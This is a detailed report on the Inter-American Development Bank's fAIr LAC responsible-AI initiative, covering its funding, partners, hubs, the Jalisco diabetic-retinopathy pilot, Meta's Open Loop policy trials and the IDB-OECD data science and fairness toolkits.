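# The partners of fAIr LAC, the Inter-American Development Bank's responsible AI initiative

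## What is fAIr LAC, and who counts as a partner?

fAIr LAC is an initiative of the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) to promote the responsible use of artificial intelligence in Latin America and the Caribbean, the region behind the last three letters of its name. The IDB created it in 2019 and runs it together with IDB Lab, its innovation and venture capital arm. On its website, fAIr LAC describes itself as a partnership between the public and private sectors, civil society and academic institutions, with the aim of influencing public policy and the region's start-ups. In practice it has been a series of small IDB projects, a collection of guides and self-assessment tools, some trials of AI in public services, and a loose network of outside organisations.

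The IDB, founded in 1959 and based in Washington, lends to governments for economic and social development. It also does research, advises ministries and trains officials. Twenty-six countries in the region can borrow from it. Its sister institution, IDB Invest, finances companies, and IDB Lab backs start-ups and early experiments. The three make up the IDB Group. In 2025 the bank approved about $17.4 billion in new development financing from its ordinary capital, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

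fAIr LAC sits at the other end of the scale. Its first project cost $0.53 million, according to the Early Warning System's *Fair LAC* entry in a public database of development-bank projects. It took the form of a technical cooperation, an IDB project that pays for advice, studies or pilots, usually as a grant and not a loan. A second one, the IDB's *Design and Execution of Pilot Projects under fAIr LAC Initiative*, added $150,000 in April 2023. Both have closed. Money on this scale buys consultants, workshops and a few trials, not a programme for a whole region, which goes some way to explain why the initiative has leaned on others from the start.

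### Why a development bank took up AI ethics

The bank explained its reasons for the initiative in a technical note, *fAIr LAC* (January 2020). It wanted AI to improve social services, chiefly education, health, social protection and help with finding work. It also wanted to narrow the region's social gaps, which it described as growing.

The case for better services rests on shortages. *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America*, an article on the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, reports that 64 million people in Latin America have diabetes and that 35% of them have never seen an ophthalmologist. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so software that reads eye images could reach patients who don't see a specialist. The article also reports that more than 22% of 18-to-24-year-olds leave school without finishing. A model that predicts who is likely to drop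 out would let a school step in earlier. But if the past records it learns from leave out poor families or reflect old prejudices, its predictions will have the same flaws, and a ministry may act on them at scale.

The fear about inequality has two parts, one of which concerns the gap between countries. The article cites a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, with only 5.4% of it going to Latin America. That forecast is old, and its precision was always doubtful. *Artificial Intelligence Framework for the Inter-American Development Bank Group* (Vargas, Muente Kunigami and colleagues, 2025) offers a better argument, based on research by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri into 25 major technologies over 200 years. Poor countries now receive new technologies sooner than they used to, but the gap in how intensively they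 use them has widened, and that gap accounts for nearly 75% of today's differences in income per head. AI is already present in every country of the region, so the danger on this view is that they will not use it intensively enough.

The other part concerns people and firms within each country. Strong companies and highly skilled workers are most likely to gain first. Vargas and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed, since less skilled workers in customer service, law and software engineering have tended to gain more from AI tools than their experienced colleagues. It is therefore still unclear whether AI widens inequality overall, but the bank's case for acting early does not depend on the answer. Legal protection is thin either way. Of the 26 borrowing countries, 17 had passed a personal data protection law by the time of the framework, and only five of those laws specifically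 covered automated decisions.

### From the first project to fAIr LAC+

Accounts of the starting date differ. Vargas and colleagues give April 2019, which fits the first project's approval on 24 April, while IDB Lab has given late 2019. The money probably came first and the public launch some months later. The date matters slightly because the framework calls fAIr LAC "pioneering", and the initiative came before the OECD AI Principles, the intergovernmental standard it later adopted, only if it started in April, a month before them.

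The first project had a narrow brief. It was to build up the bank's own skills, starting in the department for social policy, so that it could support AI in social services. The IDB designed the initiative with C Minds, a Mexican organisation that works on technology policy. An early description of the plan comes from the telecoms company Telefónica, where Dutra-Borges de Almeida, in *Telefónica joins the fAIr LAC initiative to promote the ethical use*, listed three lines of work:

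- standards and tools, including certifications and algorithmic audits (checks on how an automated system behaves and whom it might harm);
- pilots and regional hubs;
- a public debate, with expert networks, conferences and an observatory of AI use cases.

Much of this happened. Vargas and colleagues report that the initiative published work on algorithmic audits and data governance, raised awareness of bias in training data and helped carry out pilots, mostly in the social sector. They also report that projects in the region struggled to grow beyond the pilot stage, often because the organisations meant to use a system could not integrate or maintain it, and that few companies had built responsible practices into their products.

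The IDB and IDB Lab presented the next phase, fAIr LAC+, in November 2023 (Jamaica Observer, *IDB launches expanded platform for responsible AI in LAC*, 24 November 2023). The IDB (2023) promised a "one-stop-shop" in three areas where it judged the region's needs greatest: designing and applying regulation; developing, adopting and using the technology; and strengthening skills. The bank unveiled fAIr LAC+ at the annual meeting of the region's e-government leaders, the officials who buy and run public technology, whereas the first phase had grown out of social policy. New offers included help with drafting rules, accelerator programmes for start-ups, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a technology under a regulator's supervision before the rules are final.

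The announcement also included a promise to establish a Network of Centers of Excellence in AI Research and Development, through which researchers would share projects, talent and knowledge across borders. There is no public sign that the IDB set it up. Fourteen months later, Vargas and colleagues listed the main areas of work for fAIr LAC+ as policy dialogues, technical support, resources for the bank's own sectors and coordination between them. The list did not include the network. It may survive under another name or in an internal plan, but the announcement alone is not enough reason to count its prospective members among the initiative's partners.

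### The 2025 framework and the fate of the name

In January 2025 the IDB Group adopted a wider approach to AI that includes fAIr LAC as one part. The framework, by Vargas and colleagues, has three pillars: institutions and governance, data and infrastructure, and people. It resembles the plan for fAIr LAC+ and keeps that plan's work on regulation and skills almost unchanged. Adoption of the technology, previously a separate area of work, becomes a goal of all three pillars, in government and in business, alongside local innovation. Data and infrastructure replaces it as an area of work, adding computing power, broadband and public datasets. These cost far more than ethics guides and are closer to the bank's ordinary lending.

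Within this scheme, fAIr LAC+ has an internal role, which Vargas and colleagues describe as a "Group-wide coordination mechanism" meant to connect teams that were already using AI separately. A first count had found more than 80 IDB Group projects and initiatives that involved or supported AI. On paper, an initiative that began as a small outward-facing alliance was also to become a coordinating office for a large institution. An AI project in the bank's announcements is therefore not automatically a fAIr LAC project, and a company does not join fAIr LAC just by working on an IDB project.

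The fAIr LAC name was still in use in 2026, mostly on products for start-ups and investors. In April, the bank advertised for a firm to upgrade fAIr LAC 3S, an online questionnaire that small companies use to assess their own AI (ConnectAmericas, *Update and technical improvement of the self-diagnosis tool "fAIr LAC 3S"*, 2026). The upgrade is part of an IDB project, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Growth in Latin America and the Caribbean*, which began in September 2024 and is still running. IDB Lab's *From Building AI to Controlling It*, an undated article that was online by April 2026, presents fAIr LAC as the Lab's whole approach to AI governance. Besides 3S, it covers fAIr Venture, which helps investors weigh AI risks before investing in a company, and fAIr Tech Radar, which maps how the region's entrepreneurs use AI. An IDB article online in August 2026 also cites the Radar.

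By contrast, two of the bank's recent projects with governments do not have fAIr LAC in their titles. The IDB's *Supporting the Advancement of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a $650,000 project from July 2025, follows the framework's three pillars. The other is a $450,000 study of what holds back AI in public administration, which the Early Warning System lists as *Identifying challenges for the advancement of AI in the public sector*, with an update from September 2026. Titles are weak evidence, since staff may well coordinate such projects through fAIr LAC+ without advertising it. Still, the public brand seems to have shifted towards IDB Lab and its start-ups, while the bank's government work continues under the general label of AI.

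### Who is on the list

fAIr LAC publishes a list of the organisations in what it calls its ecosystem, by which it means everyone who takes part "directly or indirectly". It sorts them into four classes.

| Class | Role, in the initiative's own terms | Who appears |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Money, outside technical resources and links to international networks | Google, Microsoft, Telefónica |
| Experts | Advice on building tools and identifying good practice | Google, Microsoft, Telefónica, C Minds, CETYS, Coding Right, Northeastern, GobLab, Laura Fressoto |
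| Allies | Use of their own resources to put ethical AI into practice | OECD, UNESCO, CAF, CIFAR, Intel, Unibanco, Cinfonia, Laboratorio IA, IA Latam, Tec de Monterrey, ICT, C Minds, CINDE, C4IR, AGESIC |
| Hubs | Local bases for developing and carrying out the initiative | Jalisco: Tec de Monterrey, ICT, C Minds. Costa Rica: CINDE. Colombia: C4IR. Uruguay: AGESIC |

The organizations named are of very different kinds. CETYS and Tec de Monterrey are Mexican universities, Northeastern is an American university, and GobLab is a public-innovation laboratory at a Chilean university. Coding Right is a Brazilian digital rights group. CINDE promotes foreign investment in Costa Rica, AGESIC is the Uruguayan government's digital agency, and CAF is another development bank.

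The list has 33 entries but only 23 different names, because every organisation in a hub is also an ally, and C Minds appears three times. All three donors are also listed as experts, so companies with AI products to sell both supply resources to the initiative and advise it on what responsible AI should look like. That is a conflict of interest, whether or not it changed any guidance. Telefónica was open about its hopes, with Dutra-Borges de Almeida describing the project as a platform from which to "influence the definition of ethical standards of AI in Latin America". Coding Right and the university members could counter that influence, but the list doesn't show whose advice prevailed. It also doesn't show how much any donor gave, and under the initiative's definition a donor need not have given cash.

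The list is also undated, so it is unclear whether a name stands for a current commitment or one from years ago. The membership has certainly changed. The Telefónica article, from Luis Alberto Moreno's time as IDB president, which ended in 2020, includes as partners Canada's International Development Research Centre, Facebook, and the consultancy Everis with its parent NTT, none of which is on the list. Yet NTT DATA, part of the same Japanese group, wrote fAIr Tech Radar with the IDB. Adigital, the Spanish digital economy association, is also missing, although the IDB relies on its expertise for the project that funds the 3S upgrade. Being on the list therefore proves little about an organisation's involvement, and some organisations that did real work are missing from it.

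### Five meanings of "partner"

A more reliable guide is what an organisation did and what record there is of it. "Partner" can mean at least five things.

A partner may pay for a project, and the evidence would be a sum in the project's budget or a donor's accounts, not just the label "donor". A partner may advise, as the expert group does, and the evidence would be its members' names in a guide's acknowledgements or the minutes of a meeting. It may co-write a publication, like NTT DATA, and should then be named on the title page. Or it may run a project, which means recruiting the clinic, building or testing the software, and answering for the result. This is usually the heaviest commitment and leaves the most evidence, such as contracts, pilot reports and local press coverage.

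Finally, an organisation may only have lent its name. A logo from UNESCO or Google can help the initiative gain access to ministers, but lending it requires almost nothing of the organisation and does not oblige it to do more. If an ally has no budget line, publication or project to its credit, readers have evidence only of its goodwill. An organisation can be a partner in several of these senses. C Minds, for example, helped design the initiative and belongs to a hub.

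## What have C Minds, companies, universities and governments contributed?

C Minds contributed to more of fAIr LAC's early work than any other outside organisation. Constanza Gómez Mont founded it to apply new technologies to social and environmental problems, and the IDB is among its partners, according to *Constanza Gómez Mont*, a profile by the American technology think tank ITIF. She has also consulted for the bank, according to the World Economic Forum's *Constanza Gomez Mont*.

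After helping the IDB design fAIr LAC, the C Minds team wrote one of the initiative's first publications, *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Gómez Mont, Del Pozo and colleagues, 2020). It gives an overview of the region and brief profiles of 12 countries, with examples of AI projects that have a social purpose. The team argued that the region needed faster answers to its social and environmental problems and that AI could help if governments and companies adopted it responsibly. Collecting examples was a sensible first step because the bank had to know what already existed before it chose its own pilots, but the collection gives little idea of how well the projects worked.

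The snapshots are also old, dating from May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT. The region now has a regular survey. Its third edition, *Latin American Index of Artificial Intelligence 2025* (ILIA, 2025), covers 19 countries' conditions for AI, their research and adoption, and their governance. *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026), published by the UN's economic commission for the region, adds country profiles.

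### The Jalisco hub

The hubs were meant to base the initiative in particular places, where local partners would choose local problems to work on. The best documented is in Jalisco, the Mexican state around Guadalajara. The IDB Group, Tecnológico de Monterrey, the state government and C Minds led it. According to Salud Digital, it began in 2020 as a three-year project. IDB Lab supported it through a project carried out by the university. The hub's start-up programme favoured health, education, land and climate, and digital government, which fAIr LAC lists as the state's priorities.

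By 2023 that programme had supported more than 21 young companies. The hub also set up a laboratory to test AI on school dropout, gender violence and the early treatment of disease. Detailed results are public for only one of these efforts, an eye-screening pilot called RETINA-IA. *Implementación de inteligencia artificial para mejorar la atención de la retinopatía diabética* (Tejerina, Pérez Cuevas and García Castro, 2023) describes the pilot at length, but it was written for the IDB and is not an independent assessment.

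Diabetic retinopathy, the retinal damage that diabetes causes, was a well-chosen problem. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but Mexico's public ophthalmologists work in hospitals, not in primary clinics, and only 6% of the country's diabetic patients get a referral to an ophthalmologist.

The state health ministry picked three primary clinics in Guadalajara, where optometrists photographed patients' retinas from August 2021 to March 2022. Specialists from the state's college of ophthalmologists graded the pictures, and EyeArt, a commercial AI system cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, analysed them for about $9 a patient. The software gave a preliminary result and a specialist made the diagnosis. The state government had its own AI models, trained on public data from other countries, but the clinics did not use them to screen patients.

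The pilot screened 1,053 people, and the specialists graded them as follows.

| Specialists' grade | Patients | Sent to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No apparent retinopathy | 633 | No |
| Mild | 50 | No |
| Moderate | 64 | No |
| Severe | 28 | Yes |
| Proliferative (the most advanced) | 26 | Yes |
| Eye missing | 65 | No |
| Picture impossible to grade | 187 | Yes |

Tejerina and colleagues report that about 29% of the patients arrived without knowing they had a retinal condition, but the grades don't support that figure. It comes from adding up the last four rows, and most of those people had a picture that nobody could grade or were recorded as missing an eye. Sixty-five missing eyes is a strangely high count, and elsewhere the study's text groups these patients with those whose pictures were ungradable. An ungradable picture is a good reason to see a doctor, but it doesn't show that the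 patient has a retinal condition. Severe or proliferative disease was found in 54 people, about 5%.

The same rows make the software look better than it should. EyeArt flagged 286 of the 306 patients whom the study counts as needing referral, or 93%, and wrongly flagged 190 of the other 747. But 252 of those 306 were the patients with ungradable pictures or missing eyes, so the 93% mostly measures how well the software recognised an unusable picture. If all 20 of the patients it missed had severe or proliferative disease, it would have missed more than a third of that group. The published figures don't show how many of the 20 did.

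Of the 241 people referred to hospital, 129 went. The rest had lost interest, moved house, died or stayed away for other reasons. This is probably the pilot's most useful result, because faster detection can't save patients' sight if they never reach the ophthalmologist. The average wait for a diagnosis fell from 14 days to one or two, which Tejerina and colleagues attribute to the link with the ophthalmologists and the team's growing experience. The clinics gained cameras, dedicated staff and active recruitment at the same time as the software, so there is no way to tell how much the AI added.

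The bank's consultants nonetheless projected that expanding the scheme to seven clinics would bring benefits worth 9.5 times its costs over ten years. Their model of 8,000 hypothetical patients assumes that the new scheme would screen 91% of them, against 36% under the usual approach. To reach 91%, each clinic would have to screen eight patients every working day for six months, but the pilot averaged five to seven a day. Extra economic output from people who keep their sight makes up 95% of the benefit, and this again depends on patients turning up for treatment. The expansion may well be worth the money, but no one has measured its return.

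The health ministry's research ethics committee approved the project's protocol, but once work was under way, the team noticed that it had not properly settled who was legally responsible, who would hold the data or how far patients' consent extended. The first consent form did not cover the use of patients' data in later studies, including work to improve the AI. The partners then set up a committee of four experts in law, ethics, security and governance, who tightened access to the database and had the form changed. The experts also got the project to record patients' sex, which the doctors had not thought necessary. These safeguards worked, but the project had started without them, even though the bank's own ethics initiative backed it.

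Local work on the disease continued. Staff and students at Tec de Monterrey built their own detection system, DRAI, and credit fAIr LAC Jalisco for it. A team led from the Jalisco government describes another, for referring patients, in *Design and Validation of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence-based System* (Moya-Sánchez, Sánchez-Perez and colleagues, 2025). The state had begun its research before the pilot, so fAIr LAC can claim to have helped this work but not to have started it.

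### Costa Rica, Colombia and Uruguay

The Costa Rican hub opened in September 2021, and the country's president attended the launch. CINDE's *Costa Rica will promote the responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2021) lists five public bodies, four academic institutions and three companies, including Microsoft and Intel. CINDE itself, which works to attract foreign investors, held the civil society seat. The hub was meant to build a network of experts, develop tools to address ethical risks and encourage public discussion. A separate IDB project supported a national framework for the ethical use of AI.

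In Colombia the partner was C4IR, a centre for technology policy. The IDB credits the initiative there with developing the national policy for digital transformation and AI, and an ethical framework for AI. If that is right, it is the largest policy result of any hub, but the only support given is one line from the bank itself, and a national policy usually has many contributors.

AGESIC, the government's digital agency, ran Uruguay's hub from the start. It used the hub to carry out the state's existing AI strategy, with courses for managers, lawyers and technical staff. When fAIr LAC described the pilots, around August 2021, a model to predict which pupils would leave secondary school was nearly finished, a content assistant for the education agency Ceibal was just starting, and the health and social ministry projects had no settled use yet. The description gives no results.

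The initiative still lists all four hubs, but there is little sign that any of them is active as a hub today. Jalisco's three-year term has ended, and in 2024 the IDB described the pilots in Mexico, Colombia and Costa Rica as already completed. The host organisations still operate, and the bank planned to begin its next project through organisations that had worked with fAIr LAC, so the contacts seem to have outlasted the hubs.

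### Two policy trials with Meta

Facebook, now called Meta, was an early partner of fAIr LAC but is not on its current list. It led two of the best-documented trials in which the IDB took part. Both belonged to Open Loop, Meta's programme for policy prototypes, which are draft rules or guides that volunteer organisations try out before any government adopts them.

The first ran in Mexico from February to August 2021 and dealt with transparency and explainability. Roughly, these terms refer to whether people can find out that an AI system is making a decision about them and why it made that decision. Meta, C Minds and the IDB, through fAIr LAC, drafted a governance framework and a practical guide. Ten Mexican companies that used AI tried both and gave feedback. INAI, the national regulator for data protection and access to information, supported the work.

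The results came out two years later and, as summarised in Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability*, are mostly advice. The summary recommends that companies explain briefly and plainly how a system decides and what data it uses, and that they put the explanation where customers will see it, such as in a notification. It also recommends that the benefits of transparency outweigh the cost of providing it. The advice is reasonable, but it reflects the opinions of the participants and organisers, and the summary includes no measure of whether customers understood anything better.

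Mexico did not turn the guide into a national rule. It had no AI law when Chambers and Partners published *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025). A federal bill appeared for discussion in April 2025, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Mexico*. By then the Senate had voted to abolish INAI, one of seven autonomous bodies removed by a reform of November 2024, according to Latinoamérica21's *Governance or simulation?* (2025). The prototype lost the only public body with the authority and background to take it further. In July 2024, the state of Jalisco issued rules requiring the government's AI systems to be transparent or explainable, as quoted in a document from gLOCAL Evaluation Week (2026). The rules cover the same subject as the trial, and the partners had worked in Jalisco, but no public source links the two.

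Uruguay's trial ran from September 2022 to April 2023 and concerned privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an organisation use data while making it harder to identify the people in it. Meta and C Minds led it, with the IDB, AGESIC and the country's data protection regulator. Ten organisations tested a guide for choosing a suitable technology, and the organisers gathered their views through interviews, surveys and workshops. UTEC, the public technological university and one of the participants, wrote in *Open Loop Program* that the trial was open to companies and public bodies handling a lot of data, that testing would last three months, and that another aim was to see how the guide would work "in a metaverse context". The metaverse was Meta's main commercial bet at the time, and Uruguay's regulator seems very unlikely to have put it on the agenda unprompted.

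Open Loop's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* makes more pointed recommendations than the Mexican ones. It says regulators should judge anonymisation by whether someone who might realistically obtain the data could identify a person from it, rather than demand zero risk. It also recommends that they make clear that organisations may process personal data to make it less identifiable, fund open-source tools that small firms could use, and explore these questions in regulatory sandboxes. Many privacy specialists would agree with much of this, and it would also suit Meta, which runs Open Loop and holds data on billions of people. There is no public sign that Uruguay has written any of it into a rule.

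A trial with ten volunteer companies can reveal a page of a guide that no one understands, or a step that takes a small firm three weeks. Finding even one such problem before a rule becomes law is useful, but so small a trial can't establish how common the problem is. About a third of the time, a random sample of ten would miss a difficulty that affects one firm in ten, and these samples were not random. Companies that volunteer to test transparency or privacy rules are likely to be more willing and better prepared than the rest, so the trials probably understate how hard compliance would be. They also don't show how a company behaves when it would rather not comply.

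### A Chilean guide and a Spanish certificate

Chile never had a hub, but it has one of the more practical products. Researchers at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez and officials from the government's digital division wrote a guide to planning data science projects ethically, with support from IDB Lab. It takes public bodies through the design of systems that make or inform decisions, using Chilean examples and law, and is meant to prevent discrimination, secrecy and misuse of personal data. It had a better chance of being used than most guides because officials who would need it helped to write it. The OECD's catalogue entry *Guía Formulación ética de proyectos de ciencia de datos* records no use cases, but this is weak evidence that officials don't use the guide, since the catalogue depends on people submitting them.

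IDB Lab's largest known investment in responsible AI is its project with Adigital, the Spanish association behind the 3S upgrade. The budget is $3.2 million, about six times that of the first fAIr LAC project. IDB Lab provides $1.7 million and the rest comes from the Spanish side, about half of it in kind. The project is due to start in Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Uruguay. By the end, the bank wants 250 companies that develop AI and 1,000 small firms that use it to be using tools to assess and reduce AI risks, and it expects 400 certifications or tests.

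Adigital has more than 500 digital companies as members and already issues a certificate of algorithmic transparency. The project will build on it to create certificates for gender bias and carbon footprint. Some of the services will be free and others paid. Adigital therefore stands to gain if certificates become widely used, but it must also monitor the project, report the results and, in the third year, evaluate how the project's pilots affect the people they reach. Part of its funding depends on meeting milestones. Supervision by the bank's Chile office helps, but an outside evaluator would have been a better choice. The third year began in September 2026, so it is too early to know the results of the evaluation.

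### Company money and outside scrutiny

Technology companies have also supported fAIr LAC in smaller ways. In 2022 IDB Lab used the initiative's name for a competition for AI that reduces gender discrimination. The IDB selected 11 of the 66 entries. According to eTrade for all, the supporters included Accenture, Amazon's cloud business, Google for Startups, Microsoft and Oracle. The competition led to three funded projects, on fairer hiring, credit for women who run very small businesses, and audits of algorithms. More recent ties are more with the bank than with the initiative. They include events that give companies access to governments but don't make them partners in fAIr LAC. In September 2026, for instance, the IDB held a discussion on AI for heads of state with the investment firm Bicycle Capital and AS/COA, a forum for business and politics in the Americas.

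Firms that pay for an initiative, advise it and run its trials may end up with softer rules. This can happen without corruption if the firms choose which questions to test and voluntary guides take up time and attention that might have gone into binding law. The IDB recognizes part of this danger. In its plan for the Adigital project, it lists "ethics washing" as a risk, meaning that companies may join for the sake of their reputation, and promises strict checks and outside validation before anyone gets a certificate.

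Meta argues that an untested rule may fail at its own purpose. *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (Andrade and Zarra, 2023), written for the company, describes how more than 50 European firms tested parts of the EU's draft AI law and produced six recommendations to make it clearer and more workable. Meta has a point, because companies know things about their own systems that legislators don't, and a requirement that no engineer can interpret protects no one. But EU legislators were already considering the law and could accept or reject the firms' advice. Mexico had no such law. Companies there tested a guide that Meta had helped to write, and no legislature was in a position to correct for Meta's interests.

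There is good reason to test rules with companies, but much less reason to let a company lead the test. A regulator or a university could run the same exercise with the firms and customers or patients taking part. There is no direct evidence that Meta, Microsoft or any other company weakened a fAIr LAC product, but outsiders have very little material to check this with, such as earlier drafts or a record of whose comments the writers accepted. C Minds' position is also awkward, because it helped design the initiative, led one of its hubs and ran both trials alongside Meta.

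Almost everything published about fAIr LAC's results comes from participants. The IDB wrote the study of its own pilot in Jalisco, and Open Loop reported on its own trials. The bank has an evaluation office independent of its management, but neither the bank's case study nor its plan for the Adigital project cites a review of fAIr LAC by that office or anyone else. Criticism of fAIr LAC by name from civil society is also hard to find. Rights groups in the region do complain that AI policy leaves out the communities it affects most, and a hub where an investment agency represents civil society is a fair example.

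## What have the IDB and the OECD built together?

fAIr LAC got a set of ethical principles from the OECD, a Paris-based policy forum whose members are mostly rich countries. *Uso responsável da IA para as políticas públicas* (González, Ortiz and Sánchez Ávalos, 2020) is a data science toolkit for government technical teams that the IDB and the OECD published together. The bank later supported the AI Policy Toolkit, an OECD website for officials who write national AI policy. The IDB seems to have done most of the work on the data science toolkit but little of the work on the website.

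### Why fAIr LAC borrowed its principles

OECD countries adopted the AI Principles in May 2019, and the G20 based its own AI principles on them a month later. The OECD describes them as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The principles consist of five values and five recommendations to governments. Under the values, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, and work safely throughout its life. People should be able to understand and contest a system's results, and whoever builds or runs the system should answer for how it works. The recommendations cover research funding, the digital economy, regulation, workers' skills and international cooperation. Countries outside the OECD can also sign up, and González and colleagues list Argentina, Brazil and Peru among those that have.

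The OECD launched OECD.AI, its AI Policy Observatory, in 2020 to help governments put the Principles into practice. The site offers research, data on AI trends and a database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations.

fAIr LAC adopted the Principles because much of the field rested on "vague or undefined ethical principles", as *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America* puts it. The initiative wanted a settled framework for working out what goes wrong when someone applies an ethical principle to a real system. Borrowing one probably also saved the bank from negotiating a new text with its member governments, some of which had already signed the OECD's. But the Principles are very general themselves. A ministry that agrees AI should be fair still doesn't know how to test a model that predicts school dropout. fAIr LAC therefore began preparing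 technical guidance on problems such as skewed data and discrimination, and the joint toolkit covers the same ground.

### The data science toolkit

The toolkit's date is uncertain. The Portuguese edition has a 2020 copyright notice but cites OECD guidance from 2021, and an English form from the toolkit, the IDB's *Data Profile* (2022), was online by October 2022. The bank also has its own Spanish-only manual, *Responsible AI*, which states the same purpose in nearly the same words. Most likely the bank's team wrote the manual first and the OECD joined for a revised edition.

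The acknowledgements support this. González and colleagues give special thanks to fAIr LAC's coordinator, Cristina Pombo, and to Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University, a member of its expert group. They also thank two OECD.AI staff, Karine Perset and Luis Aranda, for their contributions. The code is in the IDB's repository, and the bank links it to a fAIr LAC project. The OECD supplied the Principles, the definition of AI and the division of a system's life into phases. So the framework is largely the OECD's, while the IDB's side appears to have produced most of the text and code. Nobody has published a budget or division of labour that would show the split more exactly.

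The toolkit is for people who know some statistics and programming. It follows an AI system through four phases, each with its own typical mistakes.

| Phase | A typical mistake | What the team should check |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Starting from the technology and not the problem | What officials will do with the results, and whether a solution without personal data would work |
| Data collection and processing | Treating the available data as a fair picture of the population | Who is missing, and whether the data measure what matters |
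| Model building and validation | Testing the model on cases it has already seen | Results on separate data, the kinds of error, and how they fall on different groups |
| Deployment and monitoring | Assuming that the model will stay accurate | Changes in the data and in the errors over time |

An American hospital algorithm shows the danger in the data phase. Its designers wanted to find the patients who would need the most care, but they had no direct measure of need, so they used past spending instead. Black patients spent less on average than white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how many of them needed care.

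González and colleagues also say that officials must decide what fairness means in a given programme, and the technical team then tests whether the model meets that definition. A model that satisfies one definition may be unable to satisfy another. In a scholarship scheme, for example, officials could aim for the same award rate in each group or the same error rate. Deleting race or sex from the data doesn't ensure fairness, since a postcode can reveal much of the same information.

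Teams record their work in three documents: a checklist, a profile of the data and a summary of the finished model. The IDB's *Robust and Responsible AI Checklist* has about 50 items. Some call for calculations, and others require teams to consult people, such as specialists who know which groups a service has historically treated badly.

### A dropout model that is 95% accurate

Many of the checklist's items cover errors because a model can have high overall accuracy and still miss the people it is meant to find. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pupils will drop out. A model that predicts "no dropout" for everyone would be 95% accurate but would find none of the 50 pupils the school wanted to help.

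Now suppose that a second model flags 100 pupils, 40 of whom really would leave.

| | Predicts "no dropout" for all | Flags 100 pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Future dropouts found | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Pupils flagged wrongly | 0 | 60 |

The second model is slightly less accurate but far more useful. González and colleagues also warn that 95% accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is rare. They recommend also checking sensitivity, the share of real cases the model finds (0% for the first model and 80% for the second), and precision, the share of flagged cases that are real (40% for the second model).

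They also prefer models that give each pupil a probability instead of a plain yes or no. The team can then choose the cut-off by weighing the two kinds of error, and should not just accept the usual default of 50%. Wrongly flagging 60 pupils does little harm if each gets a talk with a tutor, but it does more if teachers begin to treat them as likely failures.

Fairness has to be checked separately. Suppose 20 of the 50 future dropouts come from indigenous families, and the model finds 12 of them and 28 of the other 30. It catches 80% of future dropouts overall, but only 60% of those from indigenous families, compared with 93% of the rest. The model would fail equalised odds, one of the fairness definitions in the toolkit, which requires similar error rates across groups.

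Having few dropouts in the data is harder to deal with. If the team sets aside 30% of the pupils for testing, it has about 15 dropouts to test on, and finding one more or one fewer changes the measured sensitivity by almost seven percentage points. The checklist's remedy is to collect more of the rare cases, which for a school would mean using data from earlier years or other districts. The checklist's questions about errors would also have helped fAIr LAC's eye-screening pilot in Jalisco.

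### Accountability and the exercises in R

Accountability applies to all four phases and has its own chapter. González and colleagues recommend simple models, such as decision trees, where people must be able to follow how the system reached a result. For complex models, they suggest methods that explain individual decisions, for instance by identifying what would have needed to be different for an applicant to qualify. They also want teams to document the data, the code and how officials used the results, ideally well enough for an outsider to repeat the work with little or no help.

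In the Portuguese edition, the checklist includes an item on whether the team has a plan for people harmed by the results. The English checklist omits this item but keeps the one on explaining decisions to individuals. In both languages, the team fills in the checklist itself, together with the official who ordered the system. They don't have to show the answers to anyone else, so the checklist is closer to a good practice than to an audit.

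The exercises use R, a free programming language for statistics, and readers can run the code themselves. One exercise forecasts demand for a medicine or vaccine from past sales, with an error of only 4%. But sales understate demand in every week when the agency ran out of stock, so if it ordered the forecast amount plus 5%, it would run out more often than before.

This exercise contains a mistake that the toolkit warns against. The text describes fitting the model to a training set, but the printed code fits it to the whole dataset, including the weeks meant for testing. The 4% may therefore be too optimistic, though the lesson about sales and demand still holds.

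A better exercise uses Mexico's household income survey. González and colleagues train one model only on households with a mobile phone in the least deprived areas, and another on a representative sample of the same size. Among households with less than 10,000 pesos a month, the first model overestimates income by 41% and the second by 15%. A ministry that used the first model to choose who gets a cash benefit could turn away eligible families. Testing it on more households of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the poorest areas would be missing from the test as well.

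### Has any government used it?

The bank's own listings don't name any government that has used the toolkit. The current listing, the IDB's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, offers version 1.0.0 of the code. An older IDB listing promised a badge to anyone who reported reusing the toolkit or sent in the exercises from its workshop, but it doesn't mention anyone who earned one. The ethics guide for Chilean public bodies in the OECD's catalogue is a separate product. Some ministries may well have used the toolkit, since a team can download the code without telling the bank, but a development bank would have good reason to publicize a successful example.

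The toolkit is also dated. Much of its advice is for teams that train their own prediction models, but a ministry that buys access to a ready-made language model has little control over the model's training data. Such a ministry could still use the questions about whether it needs AI and what the consequences of the AI's mistakes would be.

### The AI Policy Toolkit

The OECD's newer product is for officials who write or update national AI strategies. Work on it began in 2025, when Costa Rica chaired the OECD's annual meeting of ministers. Under the first plan, described in the OECD's *Scoping Note for an AI Policy Toolkit* (2025), governments would rate their own alignment with the AI Principles on a graded scale and then receive guidance on how to improve. The plan also allowed for possible comparisons between countries.

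The version that the OECD released on 2 June 2026 has no grades. As the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* explains, its questionnaire covers six areas of policy, which it calls pillars:

- governance and institutions;
- research, investment and commercialisation;
- energy, connectivity and computing power;
- data governance;
- adoption and use;
- human capital and education.

For each measure, such as a national strategy or an AI course for civil servants, officials answer "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented". Different ministries can fill in different pillars. At the end they get a list of gaps and priorities.

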